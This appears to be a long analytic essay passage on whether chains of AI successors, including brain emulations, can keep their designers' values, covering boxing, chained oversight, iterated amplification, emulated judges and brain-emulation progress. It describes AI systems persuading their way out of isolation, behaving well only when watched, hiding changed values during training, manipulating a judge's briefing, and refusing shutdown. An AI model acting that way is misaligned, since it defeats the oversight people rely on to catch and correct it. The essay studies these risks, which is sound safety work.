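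Repeated testing can also miss a growing loss of ability, even if the tests are accurate and nobody is trying to cheat. Moser and colleagues constructed a chain of updates in which test scores rise while true scores fall. Each update makes one slow task fast enough to beat the test's time limit but breaks another slow task. They recommend occasionally retesting with a longer time limit, which would count the older versions' slow successes and make the loss obvious. They leave open how fast the damage could grow if the system proposing the updates adapted to the retesting schedule.

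### Slowing down and testing in isolation

Chalmers's "cautious intelligence explosion", in which early systems have an aversion to creating successors, would give people time to compare each generation's values with the original ones. It would help most in the crisis he describes, where a successor is built in a hurry. But the aversion is itself a value that each generation has to pass on. If a designer failed to pass it on, people might not find out until the new system had already built a successor of its own.

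Time also helps only if people know what to look for. Chalmers suggests running early AI in a virtual world, where people could watch how it behaves before giving it any access to the real one. Ideally nothing would leak out, but he concludes that this is impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI that people never observe is useless to them. Once they observe it, it can influence them, and it might offer to cure diseases and end poverty if they let it out. A superintelligent AI could work out from human psychology which offer would succeed.

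Chalmers therefore wants to stop information from leaking in as well. He thinks the AI should know as little as possible about people, including the fact that they designed its world. This is nearly impossible in a chain that begins with an emulation, although starting with one makes it easier to instil human values. The copied researcher has a lifetime of memories of people and knows how laboratories work. Its first successor would also need to know a lot about people to care for them properly.

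Chalmers still thinks isolation is worth trying with the early systems, since it is safer than giving them robot bodies immediately. If people dislike what they see, he suggests slowing the simulation down while they work on something else, because switching off a virtual world full of conscious beings would be, in his words, "a form of genocide".

### AIs that vouch for each other

In *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) proposes a chain of AIs in which the older systems stay at work. The chain runs from the most advanced AI through gradually less intelligent systems back to people, and each system helps check whether the most advanced one is trustworthy. In the story of the copied researcher, by contrast, each designer has no further part in the process after handing over to its successor.

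Armstrong also divides the work between people and the most advanced AI. The AI predicts what would happen if it followed a particular moral system, and people decide whether the result is acceptable. He chose this division because he thinks people are hopeless at predicting the consequences of some decisions but quite good at judging those consequences when they see them. This integral reasoning avoids the need to write down a complete theory of what is good, but the AI must describe the outcome honestly and in terms people can follow. Conitzer's ants suggest that some important outcomes couldn't be described that way. Armstrong calls the procedure "political and imperfect" because the result depends on who makes the human decisions and how.

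LessWrong's summary of the proposal sets out what to do if trust breaks down. If any system in the line says that it is untrustworthy, or another system says so, people collect diagnostic information and start again from scratch. They also start again if the systems pass integrity checks but behave badly. If the systems refuse to be shut down and can enforce their refusal, people can only negotiate. If the chain breaks without anyone noticing, "we're probably doomed".

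The restarts remove only the visible failures. Suppose that out of every hundred such chains, 60 would be good, 30 would fail visibly and 10 would fail invisibly. A laboratory that restarts until it sees no problem will end up with one of the 70 chains that look good, 10 of which are bad, so its chance of ending with an invisible failure rises from 10 percent to about 14 percent. Restarting is still better than accepting the first chain, which would be bad 40 percent of the time, but the laboratory will probably feel safer than it should.

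Assurances also become less reliable as the chain of systems gets longer. If each system is 99 percent reliable when it vouches for the next, and people can check only the first, the chance that every assurance is sound is 82 percent after twenty links and 37 percent after a hundred. Smaller gaps between systems make each check easier but require more checks to cover the same distance. The method would also be slow, because each creator would have to understand the system it built. Armstrong accepts this slowness and doubts that his chain would lead to anything close to the best possible future, since it would learn only from present human values.

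### Adding capability in small steps

Iterated amplification, a training method that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed, also takes small steps from a human starting point. A person with several copies of an AI as assistants should be able to do more than the person or the AI could alone. Engineers train a new AI to imitate the work of this team, then give the person copies of the new AI as assistants, and repeat. The team oversees each round of training and should be more capable than the AI being trained, so it never has to judge something cleverer than itself.

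In OpenAI's account of the method, the AI first learns some small tasks. People then break slightly larger tasks into pieces that the AI can already do. The solutions become training examples that teach the next AI to do the larger tasks without human help. If all goes well, the process ends with a completely automated system that can do very complicated tasks.

OpenAI compares iterated amplification to the training of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, but says that AlphaGo Zero's training strengthened an existing signal, while iterated amplification has to build its signal from the bottom up. The rules of Go provide a fixed reference because they determine who has won, however strangely the program plays. Kindness has no such reference, so if the training examples from the third round contain a mistake, later rounds may train on it as if it were correct.

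Mistakes also accumulate within a round. CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, gives the example of a model that behaves wrongly 1 percent of the time. If a task combines ten of its decisions and any mistake ruins the result, the task will fail 9.6 percent of the time. Christiano proposes having several copies of the model vote on each decision, which he calls reliability amplification. With three independent copies, the majority would be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and the ten-decision task would fail about 0.3 percent of the time.

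Christiano acknowledges that this can fail. Voting works only if the copies can recognize a good answer when another copy proposes it. If a question had 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy chose at random, the copies would usually all disagree, and the vote couldn't identify the bad answer. The copies also need similar abilities, since one malicious superintelligence could probably talk two honest humans into almost anything. And their errors have to be at least partly independent. A laboratory with a brain emulation could make a thousand copies of the researcher in an afternoon, and they would make excellent assistants for this method. But they would all share the same blind spots, so a thousand votes would be no better than one at catching the resulting mistakes.

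In a discussion published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about something more basic. Yudkowsky challenged Christiano's idea that a system built from trustworthy parts could become very capable and remain trustworthy. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming a system made of aligned parts is aligned. He thinks bad goals come from particular optimization pressures rather than appearing without a cause. His plan is to start with weak agents that don't have this problem, combine them without introducing it, and repeat.

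If Christiano is right, the failure rate in the simple model needn't stay at 5 percent, because a careful designer could remove the cause of failure. This would be much better than catching more failures afterwards. But the designer has to recognize every harmful pressure at every round, including those that appear only in more capable systems. Yudkowsky also doubts that the combined system could do everything it would need to. He named a system made of copies of an agent, each able to work for at most one day in total, as a likely bottleneck. If he is right, some step will require training a larger and less familiar mind, so the steps will no longer be guaranteed to stay small.

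### Keeping the original as a judge

Emulation allows a check that these other methods lack. The laboratory can store the researcher's scan on the day it is made and wake a fresh copy whenever it has an important question about the chain. The working copy may have lived for centuries and changed its mind about many things, but each fresh copy starts from the day of the scan. These copies could supply the fixed reference that kept the drift to one or two units in the earlier example. In the Gandhi story, Gandhi could give his valuables to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth pill, and the stored researcher could act as that friend.

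*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from the research group Forethought, develops this idea for institutions that want to keep their values for a very long time. Such an institution could restart an emulation, or another AI with the original values, to judge any new dilemma. The systems doing everyday work would then only need to aim to do what the judge would say, and to ask it when unsure, even if they didn't grasp the original values perfectly. This is easier to test than whether a system has all the right values, because testers can compare its answers with the judge's.

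However, the judge has to understand what it is judging. A researcher scanned in one century and woken in the next would need a long briefing on how the world had changed, and somebody would have to write it. The order of the facts might affect the verdict, and learning them might change the judge's values. The report suggests waking many copies, giving them different summaries and letting them argue. The copies could also help decide how to brief other copies. If the verdict depended on which summary a copy read first, that would be a warning sign that it wasn't based on the facts alone.

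These precautions should work fairly well against accidental bias, but they are weaker against a successor that is trying to get a particular verdict. It might be the only one able to explain its design, in which case every summary would depend on what it chose to reveal. If it obtained a copy of the scan, it could also test thousands of briefings in private and use the one that produced the verdict it was after.

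An emulation with a time limit has a disadvantage as a judge compared with a human. Moser and colleagues point out that their impossibility theorems apply only to fully automatic gates, which excludes a gate that consults a person. But an emulation with a time limit is a program, so the theorems apply to a gate that consults one, and there must be some successor that runs the judge's code and does the opposite of what the verdict assumed. Keeping the scan secret would make such a successor harder to build, but Moser and colleagues warn that the proposer learns a little more about a hidden gate each time it accepts or rejects a proposal.

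Even an honest briefing might not be enough if the stored researcher acting as judge couldn't follow it. The researcher never becomes more capable, so each generation is further beyond it than the last. The laboratory could ask the researcher about behavior and results instead of code, but the researcher could still miss a danger that nobody had thought to mention. A committee of intermediate systems might help the researcher understand, but the laboratory would then be relying on Armstrong's chain again.

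Serving as the judge could also be distressing. Each copy would wake up, learn that decades had passed and that its friends might be dead, give an opinion and then stop running. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds, although they might be harmless for some artificial ones. The researcher could agree to the role before the scan, but a copy that changed its mind after waking would have a strong claim to be heard.

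### Whether digital minds could keep their values

*AGI and Lock-in* also gives the best argument that values need not drift over time. The founders of human institutions die, and then no one can ask them about new problems. Digital minds needn't age, and computers can copy them exactly. If each stored copy of a piece of data has an independent 1 percent chance of damage, a majority of seven copies will be wrong only about once in three million times. The computer can then repair the damaged copies to match the majority and repeat the process. More efficient codes achieve the same reliability with less storage, and copies on different continents protect against fires and earthquakes. The data for a mind could last for millions of years without a permanent error.

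Error correction can't prevent a mind from changing through ordinary thinking. A clever argument for cruelty could convince an AI whose hardware is working perfectly. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI might be less vulnerable to this than people are. Human values change with hunger, age and social pressure, probably because such changes were useful to our ancestors, and a designer who understood how training forms goals could leave most of these influences out. But any useful AI has to learn about the world, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, or refer to concepts that shift as it learns, they might shift too. An AI that wants to protect every person could act very differently after revising its idea of what a person is.

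The report's remedies mostly try to keep AI systems from changing in untested ways. The institution would often reset them to states it had already tested. When a job required long experience, copies with less experience would supervise the system doing it. Testers as capable as the system could predict how it might recognize a test, and so design better tests. Even then, a system might behave badly only when it saw something its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor. The report suggests extra supervision whenever such an input appears, and tools for reading the system's thoughts directly.

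*AGI and Lock-in* calls its arguments about preserving information solid but is less sure about aligning AI and preventing drift. It considers it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift, but has no argument that rules out every source of drift. It is most confident that a society on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. A sufficiently cautious institution could ban new technology and stop its AI from doing philosophy.

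This is a strong argument against the claim that drift is inevitable. It applies much less to the copied researcher's laboratory, because testers can match the system they test if the institution never improves its AI, but the laboratory builds successors to improve on the systems it has. Error correction also preserves values only within a generation. It can keep the tenth system exactly as it was on its first day, whether that system was good or bad, but it can't carry the ninth system's values into the tenth.

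The laboratory could take advantage of digital stability by designing only three generations and then making as many copies of the third system as it liked. With a check that catches 80 percent of bad designs, three generations have about a 97 percent chance of all being good, compared with 81 percent for twenty. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes that a dominant institution could safely stop designing new systems, because it could prevent anyone else from using more capable AI with worse values. A laboratory with competitors would have to persuade them to stop as well.

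## Whether a change of values would be a loss

The argument about successors treats a departure from the copied researcher's values as a loss, but some philosophers and economists think it might be an improvement, or might not matter much. An institution that kept its values for millions of years would also keep its mistakes. For example, a medieval kingdom that had kept its values until today would still execute people for heresy.

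### Kant, Hume and cleverer successors

Chalmers contrasts two views of how intelligence relates to values. David Hume held that values are independent of rationality, so a system of any intelligence could have any values. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others. If Kant was right, and more intelligent systems are also more rational, a later system in the chain might reject its maker's values because they are mistaken. Kant also thought a fully rational being would be fully moral, in which case an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans toward Hume but isn't certain.

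Kant's view may not be good for people. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) raises the possibility that superintelligent machines designed to be friendly will one day conclude that humans don't matter and reluctantly set us aside for some higher purpose.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends a position close to Hume's. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning, including scheduling all his operations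 for Tuesdays.

A more direct argument for moral machines combines three claims: there are moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 percent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned toward the first claim, and 41 percent toward the third. Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the third claim is only about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the claim would imply that the machine hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it wouldn't have protected anyone.

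This leaves a weaker possibility, that machines usually acquire good values as they become intelligent. Dung discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that people learn to respond to moral facts and other facts together, so an AI that couldn't respond to moral facts would be worse at responding to other facts. Dung replies that a machine could be excellent at moral reasoning and still not care about the answers. He adds that engineers can train an AI to pursue almost any reward, and gives the example of systems that play a video game by moving in circles to collect points.

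A participant in *Dialogue*, an online exchange about whether goodness is a natural concept, once took the game-playing program AlphaZero as strong evidence that a system can have strategic ability without moral ability. The participant now thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, language models grasped what goodness is instead of merely mirroring human values. This would be hard to confirm, because a model that understands goodness and a model that imitates good people will agree in familiar cases. They will differ mainly where the first model disagrees with people, and nobody has a set of correct answers to check those cases against.

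On Hume's view, a successor that doesn't share the researcher's values won't tend to acquire them by becoming cleverer, so the researcher has good reason to verify its values. On Kant's view, a difference in values doesn't prove failure, because the successor may have corrected a mistake. Suppose that out of a hundred successors, 80 keep the researcher's values, 10 improve on them and 10 end up with worse ones. A check that rejects every successor whose values differ from the researcher's will reject 20, including the 10 with the best values. Separating those 10 from the 10 with worse values requires a way to tell moral progress from corruption. A successor could try to persuade the researcher that its new values are better, but a sufficiently clever one could probably succeed even if they weren't.

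### When the original values are mistaken

In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) give a reason to worry even about successors that share our values. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true (one species is native there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. Our ancestors acquired attitudes that helped them reproduce, and it would be a coincidence if those attitudes were also correct.

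Philosophers disagree about whether debunking arguments work. The most ambitious version casts doubt on every human value, which would leave the laboratory with no values to aim for. But even if philosophers never agree, a successor that has passed all its tests might later encounter a debunking argument, find it convincing and change its values.

Dale and Saad doubt that a laboratory could prevent this by hiding the arguments, since a capable AI might notice the gap and infer that the missing arguments were convincing. An AI trained to accept every debunking argument would soon lose the values its makers intended. Training it to accept only the good ones might also go wrong, because an AI that had learned to discount tribal feelings when thinking about animals might go on to discount the special importance of friends and family. It might also keep its doubts to itself during training, like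 a child in a strict religious home who waits until leaving to think about them.

A laboratory that stopped trying to preserve human values would therefore still have to check how the successor changes its mind. This might be harder than checking what the successor values now, because the laboratory would have to anticipate arguments nobody has thought of yet.

### Human generations

People already leave the world to successors whose values nobody has verified. In a 2012 comment on Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper *Intelligence Explosion*, Hanson argues that their worries don't depend much on our descendants being artificial or highly intelligent. He thinks they follow from faster change, which increases conflict between generations. Someone from 1700 would probably dislike many of our values, but few of us think the last three centuries of moral change were a catastrophe.

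One reason we don't consider the change in values since 1700 a loss is that we judge it by the values it left us with, and the people of 1700 aren't alive to object. The last members of a religious community, who still hold the old values, may well call it a catastrophe that their children have all abandoned the faith.

People also seem fairly relaxed about changes in their own values. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. He suggests that we often let our values drift because we don't know precisely what they are. An agent with a clear final goal has more reason to guard that goal, since the agent is less likely to achieve it after ceasing to want it.

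The biggest difference between children and AI successors is biological. Bostrom points out that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains were nearly identical. Human values have drifted within the limits that such brains allow. Whatever our great-grandchildren believe, most of them will probably love their children and dislike pain. Parents don't need to verify this because they know roughly what kind of creature a child is. An accurate emulation is the same kind of creature, but its first successor designed from scratch is not.

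Human change is also slow. If a human generation takes 25 years and each AI takes a month to design its successor, the chain will go through twelve generations in a year, as many as humans have had since the 1720s. People have often been able to see how new values worked out in one place before adopting them in another, and a chain that fast would leave little time for this. Hanson's own argument partly supports this worry, because he blames the conflict on acceleration.

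Overlap between generations is less clearly a disadvantage for AI. Parents and children usually share the world for decades, while the copied researcher could run alongside its successors indefinitely. But parents start out stronger than their children, use that period to teach them, and often keep most of the property long afterwards. The laboratory wants successors that are better than their designers, so there may never be a period when the designer is in charge of its successor.

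### Successors that obey the law

Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether future AI will share their values. He argues that if you were choosing a country to retire to, you would care more about whether its people would rob you than about how they answered a survey on values. His blog post *Seek Peace, Not Values* points out that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who are very unlike each other. Those people only need to be similar enough to know what to expect from one another and to translate one another's languages.

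*Chalmers Reply #2* proposes that AIs and people should use the same institutions, or at least similar ones, to keep the peace among themselves and with each other. AIs that broke a contract with a human would then weaken the rules that protect them from other AIs. This is a better reason to expect good behavior from them than gratitude would be.

Chalmers replies that the comparison with human generations fails because of the difference in power. People may have too little to offer AI systems in return for good treatment, and the systems may have little incentive to respect human law. He cites how invading societies treated indigenous ones, even though both sides were human, and suggests that the AIs' own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. Hanson's institutions would therefore work only if the AIs' values fell "within an appropriate range".

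Suppose, using invented numbers, that people own 2 percent of the world's wealth and the AIs could easily take it. If robbing people made the AIs so suspicious of each other that they lost 5 percent of their own wealth through reduced trade, they would be better off leaving people alone. But if every AI understood that only humans would be robbed, the loss might be 0.1 percent, and robbery would pay. Hanson's other recommendation, to make the distinction between "them" and "us" less prominent, is aimed at roughly this problem. It would be easier to carry out if some of the AIs were emulations, since they would make the distinction less clear.

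Law has an advantage over kindness as a target for alignment, because it already exists in writing and courts have long practice in interpreting it. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, advocates a "law-first approach" to alignment. But *Superintelligence and Law* warns that AI agents may come to write, interpret and enforce the law as well as obey it. A successor that always obeyed the law would be little comfort if it could also change the law. Even under laws that protected human property, much richer AIs might outbid people for land and energy.

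On this approach, the laboratory would have less to verify. It could check whether the successor will obey the law even when it could gain by breaking it unnoticed, rather than whether it cares about people in every way that matters. This narrower disposition is still a value, though, and each system would have to pass it on to the next. It is also hard to observe, because a system that lacks it may still obey the law when it knows it is being watched.

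### Handing decisions to AI that reflects

The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, goes further than Hanson and wants the values of future AI to change. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest essay for Forethought, he argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and revise their values as they learn. He says such AIs could be more virtuous than people, as well as cleverer and faster. He adds that almost every past society has done something monstrous, so it would be suspicious if ours were an exception.

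The essay presents a dilemma for anyone who objects that reflective AIs would end up with alien values. Either people lock in their present values, as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed theirs on everyone since, or values will drift anyway, and if they do, it is better that they follow good arguments than whatever spreads fastest. This is persuasive against someone who wants nothing to change, but weaker against someone who wants change to be slow enough for people to understand and reverse, because they can reject both locking in values and handing off to AIs.

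Much of the disagreement is about how good the future would be without a handoff. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world with no particular moral direction would have less than a tenth of the value of a good compromise between moral theories, and that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world. On those figures, a gamble with a 2 percent chance of the best world and a 98 percent chance of nothing would beat leaving the future undirected. Someone who thinks an ordinary human future is worth half as much as the best one would take the gamble only at better than even odds. The essay doesn't recommend any such gamble, and it suggests a deal in which humans keep the solar system while AIs decide what to do with more distant resources.

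It also sets conditions that people should check before a handoff:

- The AIs are not secretly scheming.
- They are good at philosophy and want to find moral truths.
- They don't want to lock in their current values.
- Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- They are intelligent enough for the decisions they will make.
- They have already done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company.

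This is more than the laboratory had to verify when it only wanted the successor to share the researcher's values. The condition about good reasons is especially demanding, because checking it requires distinguishing a sound moral argument from a merely persuasive one. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers on whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, and then asking the AIs whether there are moral facts. But Bentham's Bulldog concedes in the follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable.

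The first essay compares a human veto over wise AIs to letting a beginner veto the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But moral philosophy, unlike chess, has no rules that determine who has won. Bentham's Bulldog argues that in 500 years we will either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead. This is probably true, but it doesn't help a laboratory that has to decide this year.

Other safeguards in the essay would help with some mistakes. Governments could require leading AIs from several companies to agree on a plan, which would make it harder for one company to slip in its own interests. The AIs might still share an error if they had learned from similar data. An early handoff could also include a legal process for people to take back control, a kind of reversibility that Forethought discussed in an interview with Adelstein. This would be a valuable protection against honest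 mistakes, but only if the AIs were willing to give up power when asked, and people would have to verify that willingness too.

### Good successors and competition

A more modest aim is to build what some people call a good successor, an AI we would be happy to see flourish on its own terms even if it didn't serve us. Parents can feel this way about a child who takes up a career they don't understand. An accurate emulation of a decent person would probably qualify, even if it ignored its operators' orders.

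The good-successor view lowers the standard, because the successor's values no longer need to match anyone's exactly. But someone still has to find out whether what the successor wants is worth wanting and, as with uploads, whether the successor is conscious. Inspecting its goals would not settle whether it is conscious, so this view adds something new to verify.

The view is most attractive if competition makes preserving exact values hopeless. Suppose two designers each improve their systems by 10 percent per generation. One is reckless and produces a generation every month, while the other spends an extra month verifying each successor. After a year, the reckless designer's system will be about 1.8 times as capable as the careful one's, and after three years about 5.6 times. Designers that care little about their successors' values would therefore tend to win, unless recklessness caused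 enough disasters to cancel the advantage.

This kind of selection might at least disadvantage a rigid paperclip maximizer, which would have to verify that each successor still wanted paperclips. But it would also disadvantage an AI that stopped to think about ethics while its rivals were building. A reflective AI would presumably design successors too, and would have to check that they were still willing to reflect.

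## How close brain emulation is and whether it could come first

So far premise 1 has rested on Chalmers's philosophical argument, which gives no date. If engineers build human-level de novo AI decades before anyone emulates a person, the chain of designers will start without the benefit of a copied researcher.

### What an emulation needs

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to match a brain's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either remember or tell you that it didn't.

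Emulating a brain requires a wiring map, recordings of neural activity and a computer model. To make the map, or connectome, technicians preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph them under an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The map shows which neurons connect but not how they behave, so researchers also record activity in living animals, using electrodes or proteins that make active neurons glow. The model is a set of equations, and researchers use the map and the recordings to set its adjustable numbers, such as how quickly a neuron recovers after firing.

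The main obstacle to brain emulation is a lack of data for setting the parameters of the digital neurons, not a lack of computing power. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons points out that one chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has only 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, but there is still no good emulation of it. Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that data is the main obstacle, although they expect memory and the links between chips to become a problem for brains the size of a mouse's.

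They scored published brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored well on all ten, and some dimensions were absent from every model. The table shows roughly how far emulation of each animal's brain has progressed.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | What models can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | About ten complete maps | About half | Crawl toward a chemical |
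| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, corrections under way | 70 to 80 percent | Predict brief activity, hold position in a current |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Tens of thousands | Reproduce parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter | About 1 percent | Imitate small pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, mostly uncorrected | Tiny samples from patients | Run at full size with guessed wiring |

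Brain maps will probably keep improving faster than recordings of brain activity, because microscopes can image dead tissue slowly, while activity must be recorded as it happens. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose learning from small animals how to infer a neuron's behavior from its structure, then applying this to mammals. Schons calls the approach speculative.

A map of the worm's wiring leaves out information needed to predict its neural activity. When researchers activated its neurons one by one, signals often didn't travel as the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Even worms of the same age and sex can differ in 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections. Neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms can predict activity for up to about 20 seconds, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that predicting two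 minutes would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### Simulated flies

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-tested model of a whole fly brain. It has about 127,400 neurons, each of which adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total is high enough. The connection strengths came from the wiring map, and the researchers left only one number to adjust. When they stimulated the model's sugar sensors at a moderate rate, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's feeding tube fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the response depended on the real wiring.

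They also used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in real flies and compared the results with the model. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its feeding tube, and 10 of them did. So did 4 of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 95 percent of the types, but always guessing "no" would have been right about 87 percent. Still, the model identified 10 of the 14 types that caused this response, almost entirely from wiring, which would be very hard to do by luck.

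In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, showed a version of this brain steering a simulated body. The fly follows a taste toward food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and then eats. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the program passes what the body senses to the brain every 15 milliseconds and passes a few commands back. It uses only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body. These neurons steer separate controllers, which engineers had trained to imitate walking flies, and the controllers move the legs. The fly also has a simulated visual system, but Eon calls its signals "decorative" because they hardly affect what the fly does.

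Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm online that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies, an organization that works on brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu accepts that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggests calling it an embodied model.

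*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill et al., 2026) shows that realistic walking in a simulated fly is weak evidence that the fly's brain has been emulated accurately. The team connected a worm's neural wiring to a simulated fly body and trained a neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the skill must have come from the training.

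A laboratory could make the same mistake when emulating a person. If it trained some parts of the emulation to fill gaps in the scan, those parts might produce normal behavior without the person's reasons for it. This is the difficulty in premise 5, but it arises before the copy has designed anything.

The fly's wiring map has improved since Eon's demonstration. In September 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced that HHMI Janelia, Google and others had mapped a male fly's brain and central nervous system. The map contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. It includes the nerve cord, which Eon's model lacked, so researchers could now try to replace some of the trained controllers with real circuits.

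Within days, people had connected the map to video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of these demonstrations didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had been overtrained on one song and hardly used its visual input.

### Why learning matters for values

Real flies learn from experience. For example, a male remembers being rejected by a female. Even genetically identical flies differ in their lasting habits, such as a preference for turning left. Eon Systems says its simulated fly largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states like hunger.

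Researchers disagree about whether an emulation has to learn. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary of a report by Zanichelli and colleagues, lists the requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". They include nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map and realistic timing, but not learning. Schons, a coauthor, argues in his own essay that the wiring of any viable emulation must change in response to activity.

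Schons's standard is the right one for the argument about successors. A copied researcher whose synapses never changed might manage a minute of sensible conversation, but it couldn't remember yesterday's experiment and could hardly spend months designing an AI. Premise 3 therefore assumes an emulation that learns.

Having someone's values also involves learning from experience as they would. A decent person who hurts a friend usually feels terrible and behaves better next time. If the copy has all the researcher's memories but slightly wrong rules for changing its synapses, it might answer every question about its values correctly on the first morning, then grow colder or more reckless over the following months. A psychiatrist who interviewed it only on that first morning would miss the problem.

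The rules by which synapses change during learning are hard to measure because mapping synapses destroys the tissue, so nobody can map the same brain twice to see what has changed. Researchers can grow neurons in dishes and examine different ones at different times, but those neurons may not learn as they would in a living brain.

A laboratory in a hurry could instead use machine learning to find rules that make the emulation perform well. This would select rules that help the emulation learn effectively, whether or not it learned as the researcher did. The more gaps the laboratory filled this way, the weaker the case for premise 2 would be, and with enough of them the result would be a brain-inspired AI with the researcher's memories.

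### Costs and dates

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on small animals. Correcting the tracing of a single mouse neuron currently costs about $1,000. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion and a human brain $86 trillion. Schons calculates that to map either brain completely for a billion dollars, the price per neuron would have to be $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. That would require a hundredfold reduction for the mouse and a hundred-thousandfold reduction for the human.

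Three recent advances make mapping a brain less hopeless. Technicians can swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, which makes synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. They can also give each neuron its own combination of colored proteins, so that software can tell neighboring neurons apart. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER reduces human correction about eightyfold. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that correcting a mouse map would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough. That seems optimistic, because an eightyfold reduction would still leave $90 million to $260 million for corrections alone.

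He suggests that a first human map would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. He budgets less for the first human emulation, tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s, so he must be counting on prices to keep falling. He calls these numbers optimistic and says the first human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that. His estimates also depend on someone first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, which he expects within three to eight years.

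Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals and preserve nobody's personality, so even these wouldn't be copies of a particular researcher. They would be more like Emma, the composite mind in Bradley and Saad's story, who had no original to share values with.

An early emulation would also be slow and extremely expensive. Schons estimates that running even a simple model of a human brain would take about 20,000 GPUs, the chips that also run today's AI. At $2 per GPU per hour, an hour of the copy's time would cost $40,000, which is 200 times the rate of a researcher who charges $200 an hour. This estimate is good evidence for premise 3's claim about cost.

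The speeds Hanson and Eth imagine look much less likely. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs at 1/120 of real speed, with wiring extrapolated from a coarse MRI scan. An emulation that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would have to run 120,000 times faster than this simulation. If it updated its neurons every tenth of a millisecond of its own time, thousands of chips would have to exchange signals ten million times a second, and light travels only 30 meters between exchanges. Better hardware or a simpler model might get around this, but the first emulations would probably run at roughly human speed. That would avoid 250 years of drift before they delivered a design, but it would also prevent them from doing a century of safety research in a year.

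### What experts have guessed

*Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) describes an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach human-level AI. The Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, held a workshop in 2011. According to the report by Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser, participants there put the chance that brain-inspired AI would arrive before emulation at 85 percent, and thought by a very narrow margin that speeding up emulation research would increase the danger.

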